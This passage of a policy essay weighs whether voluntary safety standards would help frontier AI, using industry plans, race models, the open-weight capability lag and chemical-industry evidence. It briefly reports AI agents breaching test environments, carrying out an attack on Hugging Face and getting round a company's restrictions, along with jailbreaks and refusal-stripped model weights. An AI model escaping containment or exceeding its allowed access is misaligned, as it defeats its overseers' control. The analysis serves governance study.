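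OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Most of what is known about the plan comes from people who spoke anonymously to The Information. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays their account in the most detail. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, settle how laboratories should carry out their existing promises, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself.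 The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, and members disagreed about how much to add to it.

The authority's scope was just as uncertain. It would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but the companies had not settled who could join. The working group did not expect the first round to include Meta, which Adler used as his example of slow adoption, or many developers of open-weight models, although it could include them later if their models became capable enough. These exclusions led to complaints that the leaders would write rules to keep out their rivals.

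The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers. Without such powers, a company that disliked a test result could ignore it or leave.

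In September the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. An aggregator's report of a launch in October does not fit that timetable. The Ya Libnan and CNA reports on the companies' appeals of 30 November and the White House meeting of 3 December do not mention a working authority. As of early December 2026, it is safest to treat the authority as a plan.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The National Law Review, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check whether the monitoring works. They also agreed to bring in an external auditor, have an independent board committee oversee the results, and meet regularly to develop standards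 and best practices. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and the companies need not publish the audits.

The companies had promised very little that was specific. AI Central observed that every leading laboratory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight, so the signatories may have described what they were already doing. The 3 December meeting made the promises more concrete. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would hire an external auditor and announce how they would monitor their models, partly to keep the models from entering other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance.

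Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates. But the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor or what the auditor should test, and the authority that would accredit auditors may not exist by the deadline for hiring them. Each company could therefore choose and pay an auditor that uses its own method. Amodei apparently does not expect voluntary promises to be enough. On 30 November he wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

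Neither effort would produce a consensus standard in ISO's sense, because a handful of companies would agree on the text outside any recognised standards body. They might write it faster than ISO's committees and know more about the models, but they would be setting rules for themselves with fewer outsiders involved. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies founded with Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern by creating new institutions.

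The plan for the authority also suggests that the concern about expert time is serious. According to 李, the working group's list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Barnes runs METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Christiano advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group may not have approached everyone on the list, but it was considering people who already hold important jobs in AI safety. If only a few people can do this work, each new body takes some of them away from other work.

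### How advocates of a floor answer

Advocates can reply that they never offered standards as a solution for the leading developers. Cihon conceded, in his comment beneath the 2022 essay by O'Keefe and colleagues, that standards have difficulty influencing those developers, and O'Keefe and colleagues expected the law to bind them. On this view, the critics have shown that standards are insufficient, which the advocates already accepted, but not that they are useless. A government can require audits of a frontier developer and also encourage a hospital's suppliers to follow ISO/IEC 42001.

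The reply about expert time is fairly good too. The people who write management-system standards are often specialists in compliance and auditing, and few of them could design a test for a dangerous ability. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from the committees, so the leaders' safety researchers can hardly be losing much time there. The authority would take more of their time, but setting standards for the leaders requires that, and such standards are what the critics want. The objection would be stronger if ISO's committees tried to cover tests of the most advanced models, since they would then need the same few people.

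Advocates can also cite the 2026 incidents. Anthropic blamed its breaches on wrongly configured tests. Ordinary good practice in computer security includes checking that a test environment has no route to real systems and watching for unexpected traffic. OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which suggests that its monitoring was poor as well. The most capable developers can thus lag in security practice, and a minimum standard for containment and monitoring might help the companies the critics have in mind.

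This reply has two weaknesses. First, Roberts and Ziosi list Anthropic as a user of ISO/IEC 42001, and if the company was following that standard in the spring of 2026, the standard did not prevent the errors. It may have prevented others that nobody knows about, but a standard for managing an organisation evidently leaves room for a badly configured test. Second, although a more specific standard might do better, an agent got round OpenAI's restrictions in September after the company had strengthened its controls. This looks more like a problem that common practice does not yet solve than like neglect of common practice.

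The leading developers also have their own reasons to improve. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the heads of both companies pointed to recent decisions, made without any consensus standard, to pause the testing and release of models that fell short on safety. A standard would add something only if it made a company pause when it would otherwise have continued, and that would require a penalty for ignoring the standard. Until a law or a gatekeeper imposes one, the advocates' strongest argument still concerns other firms, including those that may reach the leaders' present abilities within months.

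## Whether the danger lies with the leaders or the followers

A firm that can match the leaders within months could matter as much as they do, or hardly at all, depending on how each firm's precautions affect the overall risk. If one careless developer can undo everyone else's precautions, the most useful thing a standard could do is improve practice at the weakest firms. If the danger is greatest while only one company has a new ability, better practice among its followers comes too late.

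### Three ways for separate efforts to combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules for how individual contributions combine into a shared benefit. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the defence of a city. Under the total-effort rule, the citizens build one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their work. Under the weakest-link rule, the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

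Whose effort counts depends on how individual efforts combine. Varian assumes that each party weighs the value of a working system against the cost of its effort. Under total effort and best shot, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others free-ride. Under weakest link, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, because nobody benefits from exceeding the lowest effort. Adding parties therefore tends to make a total-effort system more reliable, since a newcomer may have more to gain relative to its costs than anyone already there, and a weakest-link system less reliable, since a newcomer may have less.

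Varian also works out how the law should treat a party whose carelessness causes a failure. If that party always had to compensate the others in full, the others would have no reason to take care themselves. This does no harm when one party does all the work anyway, but under the weakest-link rule everybody has to make an effort, so a court should set a standard of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it. The standard also gives everyone a common target, which helps because the parties could otherwise settle at one of several lower levels of effort.

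A consensus standard could supply that level of care, which is probably the best theoretical argument for a floor. The argument depends on a court or regulator being able to penalise the weakest party, which may be difficult if that party is a developer in another country.

### Which rule fits which harm

Misuse comes closest to the weakest-link rule. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can choose the least guarded model that is capable enough, so one developer's refusals may only send them to another. Dozens of models can write a convincing scam email, and many are already on people's computers, so minimum safeguards for new models would change little. But perhaps only the leaders' models can find a new flaw in well-tested software, in which case a small firm's poor safeguards don't matter yet for that task.

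The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

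Better refusals would not solve this, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove them. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" versions, whose refusals third parties have removed, on platforms such as Hugging Face. The leaders' safeguards fail too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can repair a model it hosts, while nobody can recall downloaded weights. A minimum standard for open-weight developers would therefore have to cover what they test before release and when they should withhold the weights.

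The total everyday harm from deployment is the sum of the harm each firm causes. A biased recruitment tool hurts the applicants it screens, even if a rival's tool is fair. If a standard improves ten firms out of a hundred, it prevents the harm those ten would have caused, even if the other ninety ignore it. Varian's account of free-riding fits less well here because it assumes that everyone shares one outcome, whereas a bank cannot avoid complaints about its own chatbot by relying on another bank's efforts.

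None of the three rules fits loss of control well. One failure might be enough, as under the weakest-link rule, but the chance of a serious failure depends on a model's capability as well as on the developer's care. A careless firm with a weak model may pose no threat, and when a leader trains a model with a new ability, the risk from that ability depends on that leader alone. Research on control is closer to the best-shot rule. If one laboratory found a reliable way to contain agents and published it, every developer could use it. Each developer would still have to apply the method, though, and a standard might help with that.

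Theft of model weights looks like a weakest-link problem within a single company, since a thief needs only one way in. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses a contest in which the defenders are as strong as their weakest member and the attackers as strong as their best. A single attacker can do all the work while the rest free-ride, and that attacker may not be the one with the most to gain. The weakest-link rule fits badly across companies, because a thief who wants the best model gains little by robbing a company with a poor one. Suppliers are an exception, because a standard that improves security at a small contractor with access to a leader's systems also protects the leader.

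### A worked example of total risk

If followers can cause disasters too, and not just small harms, a floor is worth more. Some invented numbers show how far it would cut the risk. Suppose one leader has a probability pL of causing a disaster in a given year, and each of n followers has a probability pF. The chance that nobody causes one is the product of every firm's chance of avoiding it, so the total risk is

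1 − (1 − pL)(1 − pF)ⁿ.

If the leader's risk, pL, is 2% and each of ten followers has a risk of 0.2%, the total risk is about 3.9%. A standard that halved every follower's risk would lower the total to about 3.0%, as would halving the leader's risk. If pL is 10% instead, halving every follower's risk lowers the total only from about 11.8% to 10.9%, whereas halving the leader's risk lowers it to 6.9%.

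In both cases the standard lowers the total risk by roughly one percentage point. The number of followers also matters. With fifty followers at 0.2% each and a leader at 2%, the total risk is about 11.3%, and halving each follower's risk lowers it to 6.8%.

The formula assumes that a disaster at one firm makes a disaster at another neither more nor less likely. This is doubtful for AI, since followers often copy the leaders' methods and could copy their mistakes. In the extreme case, where the followers fail only when the leader also fails, the total risk is the leader's 2%, and halving the followers' risk does not reduce it. Misuse also breaks the assumption, because if nine of the ten followers improve their safeguards, a determined attacker can turn to the tenth. The standard may therefore prevent much less harm than the formula suggests.

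### How far behind the followers are

The risk a follower poses also changes as it gains abilities that only the leaders used to have. Most measurements of how far followers lag behind leaders compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of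 statistical resamplings of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the delay rose to six months. Its previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Companies do not always release their best closed models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. It also warns that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the companies that host open-weight models for testers sometimes run them badly.

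*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured only hacking ability. It estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps without help, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on the range result because it had fewer ranges than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly shorter.

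CAISI's tests of the same model gave similar figures. The model was close to a closed model from four months earlier in hacking, and to one from six months earlier overall. Tom's Hardware mentions a September report from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that put the general gap at just over four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, gives the newest estimate for hacking, which is six to seven months as of 16 October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

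The leaders' progress in the spring of 2026 may explain the longer delay. AISI saw some of the largest jumps since it began testing when it evaluated Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, and warned that open-weight models might not repeat them as quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports this warning. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. The US models gained the ability to run any code on the target in about 20 of 41 exploit tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

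Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay for the best open-weight model, though the real delay may be longer. The estimate is less informative about other followers. Meta's Muse Spark, a closed model from April 2026, scored about the same on Epoch's index as Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier, though the margins of error are wide. Most smaller developers are probably much further behind than Z.ai or Moonshot.

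### Whether a standard could arrive before the danger spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why new abilities appear first at the leading developers and then spread. Training a model to a given level costs less over time because chips improve and better algorithms need less computation. This has an access effect, in which more firms can afford to reach a given level, and a performance effect, in which a firm with a fixed budget can reach a higher level than before. The largest investors also benefit from the performance effect, so they can remain ahead and reach each new ability first, including the dangerous ones.

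A simplified calculation shows how a smaller budget delays a follower. Suppose a model's ability depends only on the developer's budget multiplied by what each dollar buys, and that what each dollar buys doubles every six months for everyone. A follower with a quarter of the leader's budget needs two doublings, or a year, to reach the leader's present level. A follower with a sixteenth of the budget needs four doublings, or two years. Poorer firms still reach that level, but by then the leader has advanced beyond it.

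Followers can gain new abilities without training a model from scratch. Pilz, Heim and Brown discuss published model weights and industrial espionage, both of which can spread an ability to people who could never have afforded to develop it. Followers can also improve a model they already have. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at coding and agentic work solely by further training (fine-tuning) GLM-5.2.

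This account supports both the critics' claim that each new danger starts with the leaders and the advocates' claim that the same danger later exists at firms with fewer safeguards. AISI treats the interval as time for defenders to use the best closed models to repair weaknesses before attackers have something similar. Defenders may need to be quick, because in October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

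Since even ISO's shortest route takes nine months, no committee could write a consensus standard in that time. A committee could instead write the general rule in advance. The standard might require developers to test for a list of dangerous abilities before release, and to delay publishing the weights if a model passes a threshold. A faster body could maintain the list and the thresholds, roughly as Roberts and Ziosi recommend. Leaders could also help by reporting an ability when they first find it. Estimates of the delay mostly start from a model's release, and a company may have used the model internally for some time before that.

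At least one follower, Z.ai, has already delayed a release for safety testing. It held back GLM-5.3's weights because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. By mid-October Epoch was counting GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so the delay was fairly short. Still, it suggests that a rule about testing before release would be at least somewhat familiar to such firms. A common rule could specify which tests developers must run during the delay and which results should extend it.

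### Whether careful followers would let a leader be careful

Followers may also make the leaders hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

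If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's caution depends on Δ, the difference in capability between it and the runner-up. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up's expected value is s(1 − e). Overtaking pays only if

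s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e.

The leader sets its safety level s to the gap Δ divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1, because any more caution would tempt the runner-up to overtake. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one in two. If the gap falls to 0.15, the chance of disaster rises to three in four. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

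Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a minimum standard, but one is easy to add. Suppose the runner-up must keep its safety at or above a floor f. It can't overtake a leader whose safety is f + Δ or less, however much it wants to. The leader can therefore set its safety at the larger of Δ/e and f + Δ, up to a maximum of 1. In the example with a gap of 0.3, a floor of 0.4 lets the leader raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.7, which cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 30%. A floor of 0.2 or less has no effect, because the leader could already choose a safety of 0.5 without it.

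This is an argument for a minimum standard, even one that does not bind the leader. But the standard must bind the runner-up, which in practice is usually another leading developer. At the end of April 2026, OpenAI's best model scored about 159 on Epoch's index. Google's best was less than 3 points behind, and the best open-weight model was almost 8 points behind. In the theoretical model, only the gap to the nearest rival matters, so better safety practice at small developers and deployers would not relieve the pressure on OpenAI.

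The leader must also believe that the runner-up is complying, which is difficult when safety practices are hard to see from outside. And the standard must not help the runner-up catch up. If it spread know-how that narrowed the gap by 0.1, it would cancel the benefit of raising the floor by 0.1. Audits could also increase risk-taking by revealing capabilities, since Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took more risks when they knew one another's capabilities than when nobody knew anyone's, including their own.

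The model leaves out much of what happens in the industry. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, which assumes a disaster hurts them all equally. That may be reasonable for a global catastrophe, but not for a failed product or a hacked customer. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas companies release new AI systems every few months and share the market.

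*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a gloomier model, in which the players fear coming second more than a catastrophe they would all share, however large, and so deploy as if the risk did not exist. The intuition is that a firm gains little from holding back if it expects a rival to go ahead anyway. If that is right, a minimum standard would ease the pressure on a leader only if it stopped careless rivals from deploying, which a document that merely described good practice would not do.

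Much of the pressure from open-weight followers also comes from their low prices. AISI estimated that one long run on its cyber range cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that leading US companies were calling for a slower pace partly out of "commercial anxiety". A safety standard might raise the followers' costs a little, but it would not close most of a price gap like DeepSeek's.

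## Whether voluntary standards made firms safer in other industries

The case for a floor depends on careless firms adopting a standard and then taking more care. Few AI firms have followed any standard for long enough to test this. But chemical companies and manufacturers have followed voluntary standards for decades, and economists have compared their pollution and accident records with those of companies that did not adopt them. These comparisons are easy to misread because the firms chose whether to adopt.

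### Separating what a standard does from who adopts it

Suppose that firms with a safety certificate have 5 injuries a year per 100 workers and firms without one have 8. The standard may have prevented injuries, or careful firms may have been the likeliest to seek a certificate. Economists call a difference that existed before adoption a selection effect, and the change that adoption itself causes a treatment effect. The gap that a researcher observes is the sum of the two:

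observed gap = treatment effect + selection effect.

Suppose certified firms have 5 injuries and other firms have 8. If the certified firms would have had 7 without the standard, the treatment effect is −2 and the selection effect is −1. Selection can also work the other way. If the adopters were dangerous firms that would otherwise have had 11 injuries, and the standard still prevented 2, they would have 9 injuries to the other firms' 8, and a simple comparison would make the standard look harmful.

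Nobody can observe what an adopter would have done without the standard, so researchers have to estimate it. One method is matching, which pairs each adopter with a non-adopter of similar size, industry and past record. Researchers often match firms by propensity score, the estimated probability that a firm with given characteristics would adopt. Matching removes only the differences that appear in the data. If a new, safety-minded chief executive both sought the certificate and reformed the factory, the estimate would wrongly attribute the effect of those reforms to the certificate.

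Researchers can also compare each firm with its own past. If injuries fall from 8 to 5 at firms that adopt a standard and from 6 to 4 at other firms, the estimated effect is the difference between the declines of 3 and 2, or 1 fewer injury. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out any constant difference between the groups, such as a more dangerous line of work. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount. That is doubtful if firms sign up after an unusually bad year, since most of them would have had fewer injuries the next year anyway.

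A third method uses an instrumental variable, something that makes firms more likely to adopt a standard but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Suppose that 60% of firms under some outside pressure adopt a standard, compared with 20% of other firms, and that the first group has 1.0 accidents a year per 100 plants and the second has 1.4. If the pressure affects accidents only through adoption, the effect of adoption is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, or 1 fewer accident a year per 100 adopting plants. Researchers can rarely prove that the pressure has no other effect on accidents, so they have to argue for it.

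### Responsible Care and pollution

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In response, the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. All its members had to adopt the programme, which was not a consensus standard because the association wrote it for them. It resembled a management-system standard in that its six codes listed more than 100 practices but set no pollution levels for firms to meet. One code required members to keep reducing waste, and a firm could in principle have complied by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to verify.

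King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 US chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions data from the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants must report, and weighted the chemicals by toxicity. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions differed from the estimated norm for its size and sector.

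Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large firms and those with well-known names. King and Lenox had predicted that dirty firms would be more likely to join because they had the most to learn from the programme and the most to hide. If every firm displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell which ones are careless, and after an accident a firm can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) lists the resulting problems as adverse selection (bad firms join for cover), moral hazard (members neglect what nobody checks) and free riding on other firms' efforts. The legal benefit that Mueller and Yoo count in favour of standards therefore also gives careless firms a reason to join without changing much.

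Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler of King and Lenox's two models, members improved their scores more slowly, and the difference was statistically significant. The other model compared each firm with itself over time, and the difference was no longer significant. Because that model relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, though they were more confident that it had not helped.

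The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more for non-members than for members, perhaps by drawing public attention to firms that had not joined. But other changes around 1990 could have produced the same pattern, and the study has only three earlier years for comparison.

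The study also has weaknesses that could have hidden a benefit. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Emissions tend to fall in jumps when a plant replaces its equipment, so yearly changes are hard to explain, and the models account for little of the variation. King and Lenox had to estimate plant sizes in earlier years from the production ratios that plants reported. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later found these ratios unreliable, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report its ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

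In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to deal with selection more directly. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used the characteristics of a firm's other plants as an instrument for whether it joined the programme. For example, pressure from local regulators on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey may lead Dow to join, but it gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. This assumes that cleaner methods at one plant do not make it much cheaper to clean up another.

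They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all plants, so membership would have cancelled nearly four years of progress. An earlier working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found a smaller increase. Pollution per employee was about a quarter higher at members' plants before correcting for selection and about 5% higher afterwards, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The size of the harm evidently depends on the sample and method, but neither estimate is consistent with a large improvement.

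Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply to the early findings, which was that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to obtain outside certification.

Two studies tested whether certification helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010, using instruments for membership, and found no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a difference-in-differences comparison of 1,136 plants over the same years and found that the new requirement had no significant effect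 on the frequency or severity of accidents. These results count against the idea that Responsible Care disappointed only because nobody checked compliance. They don't prove that certification did nothing, particularly for accidents, which are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement.

### Responsible Care and accidents

The programme may have done better on accidents, although members' plants had more of them than other plants did. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, count 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for the others.

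The study's instrument was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that were hazardous air pollutants. US law already required firms to control these, so a firm with a large share could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost and had more reason to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the share should not affect accidents directly, because an incinerator that burns waste gases does not stop a worker from falling or a vessel from exploding. This is reasonable, but a plant that emits more hazardous gas may also run more dangerous processes. They tried to account for this by controlling for each plant's pollution.

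By this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented. If that is closer to the truth, members would have had about 2.25 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme, and the reduction was nearer 30%. Even on the smaller estimate, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the avoided losses at $180 million a year.

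The larger estimate is somewhat doubtful. It was significant only at the 10% level, a looser test than the usual 5%, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant at all. The study also estimates that membership prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants that were either process accidents, such as leaks and explosions, or linked to breaches of rules that the programme covers. These accidents are a subset of the 304, so membership can't have prevented more of them than of all accidents unless it caused other accidents. The model probably couldn't give reliable estimates from so few events, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

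Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why Responsible Care might reduce accidents but not pollution. Fewer accidents can lower a firm's liability and insurance costs, but a firm often gains nothing from emitting less of an unregulated chemical. Managers can prevent some accidents by being more attentive, and workers will cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt, whereas a large cut in pollution usually requires new equipment. Responsible Care was fairly good at directing attention, since it made chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their counterparts at regional meetings, but it did not pay for equipment.

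AI safety practices also differ in what they cost and whom they benefit. Recording incidents or checking that a test environment has no route to the internet costs a firm little, and the firm itself may suffer if it doesn't do so. Protecting model weights against a skilled thief or delaying a profitable release costs far more, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the firm. If the chemical industry is a guide, a voluntary standard is more likely to work for the cheaper practices. The evidence comes from one programme and a fragile accident estimate, so the comparison is only suggestive.

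### Three standards from outside AI

ISO 14001, the environmental standard Cihon took as his precedent, and ISO 9001, the quality management standard, are more like ISO/IEC 42001 than Responsible Care is, because both are management-system standards with outside certification.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, analysed more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Facilities certified to ISO 14001, a voluntary standard, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the standard has limited power to monitor and punish the firms that adopt it (the "weak sword" of the title). The result held after they controlled for each facility's past emissions and compliance record, and for the possibility that its performance had influenced its decision to join. In a companion article on nearly 3,700 facilities,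 Potoski and Prakash (2005) concluded that certified facilities also complied with the law better than they would have without the standard.

A strict law, with inspectors and penalties, already applied to all these facilities. ISO 14001 may have helped them comply with it, in which case the result is weak evidence about industries with no such law. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a less encouraging study of Quebec's pulp and paper industry, in which pollution rose at mills with ISO 14001 relative to comparable mills. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* cites several more studies on each side.

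Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average earnings grew faster. Levine and Toffel's 2008 working paper reports that injury rates fell slightly at adopters but total injury costs did not.

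ISO 9001 is about consistent quality, so one would not expect it to have a large effect on injuries. A few very expensive cases could also hide a small improvement in total injury costs. The online appendix to Levine and Toffel's article shows that recent injury costs averaged about $8,000 a year per company, with a maximum of nearly $28 million. Levine and Toffel included past injury costs in the matching, which makes it less likely that adopters were already safer. But matching cannot rule out that adopters had better managers. The large difference in survival suggests that they may have, since a quality certificate by itself seems unlikely to save so many firms from closing.

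OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 replaced in 2018, is the most relevant standard here because it covered safety at work. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) examined 211 listed US manufacturers with the certificate. They used an event study, which compares a firm's results around an event, in this case certification, with what researchers would otherwise have expected. Safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability all improved. The gains were larger at firms with complex operations and at firms with tightly coupled ones, in which a fault at one stage quickly affects the next. However, companies large enough to be listed seldom lack the resources to find out what good practice is.

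In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) ask whether a workplace with certified procedures is any safer, a question that also applies to ISO/IEC 42001. *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, an earlier version of the study, joined records from some of the world's largest certification companies to injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is a better source than the firms' own accounts of their safety. BSI's *Do Management Systems Really Improve Health and Safety Performance?* promotes the research with a figure of 20% in favour of adopters. BSI sells certification, so its summary needs more caution than the study.

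| Study | Standard and outcome | Sample | Method | Average result for adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Responsible Care, toxic emissions | 3,606 US plants, 1987–1996 | Regression, with and without comparing each firm with itself | No faster improvement than non-members |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Responsible Care, toxic pollution | 3,278 US plants, 1988–2001 | Instrumental variables | Pollution 15.9% higher |
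| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Responsible Care, serious accidents | 2,963 US plants, 1988–2001 | Instrumental variable, then matching | 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants, or 0.66 fewer with matching |
| *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* | Certification within Responsible Care, emissions | 821 US plants, 1996–2010 | Instrumental variables | No discernible effect |
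| Li and colleagues | Certification within Responsible Care, accidents | 1,136 US plants, 1996–2010 | Difference-in-differences | No significant effect |
| Potoski and Prakash | ISO 14001, air emissions | Over 3,000 US facilities | Regression that allows for past record and selection | Larger reductions than at uncertified facilities |
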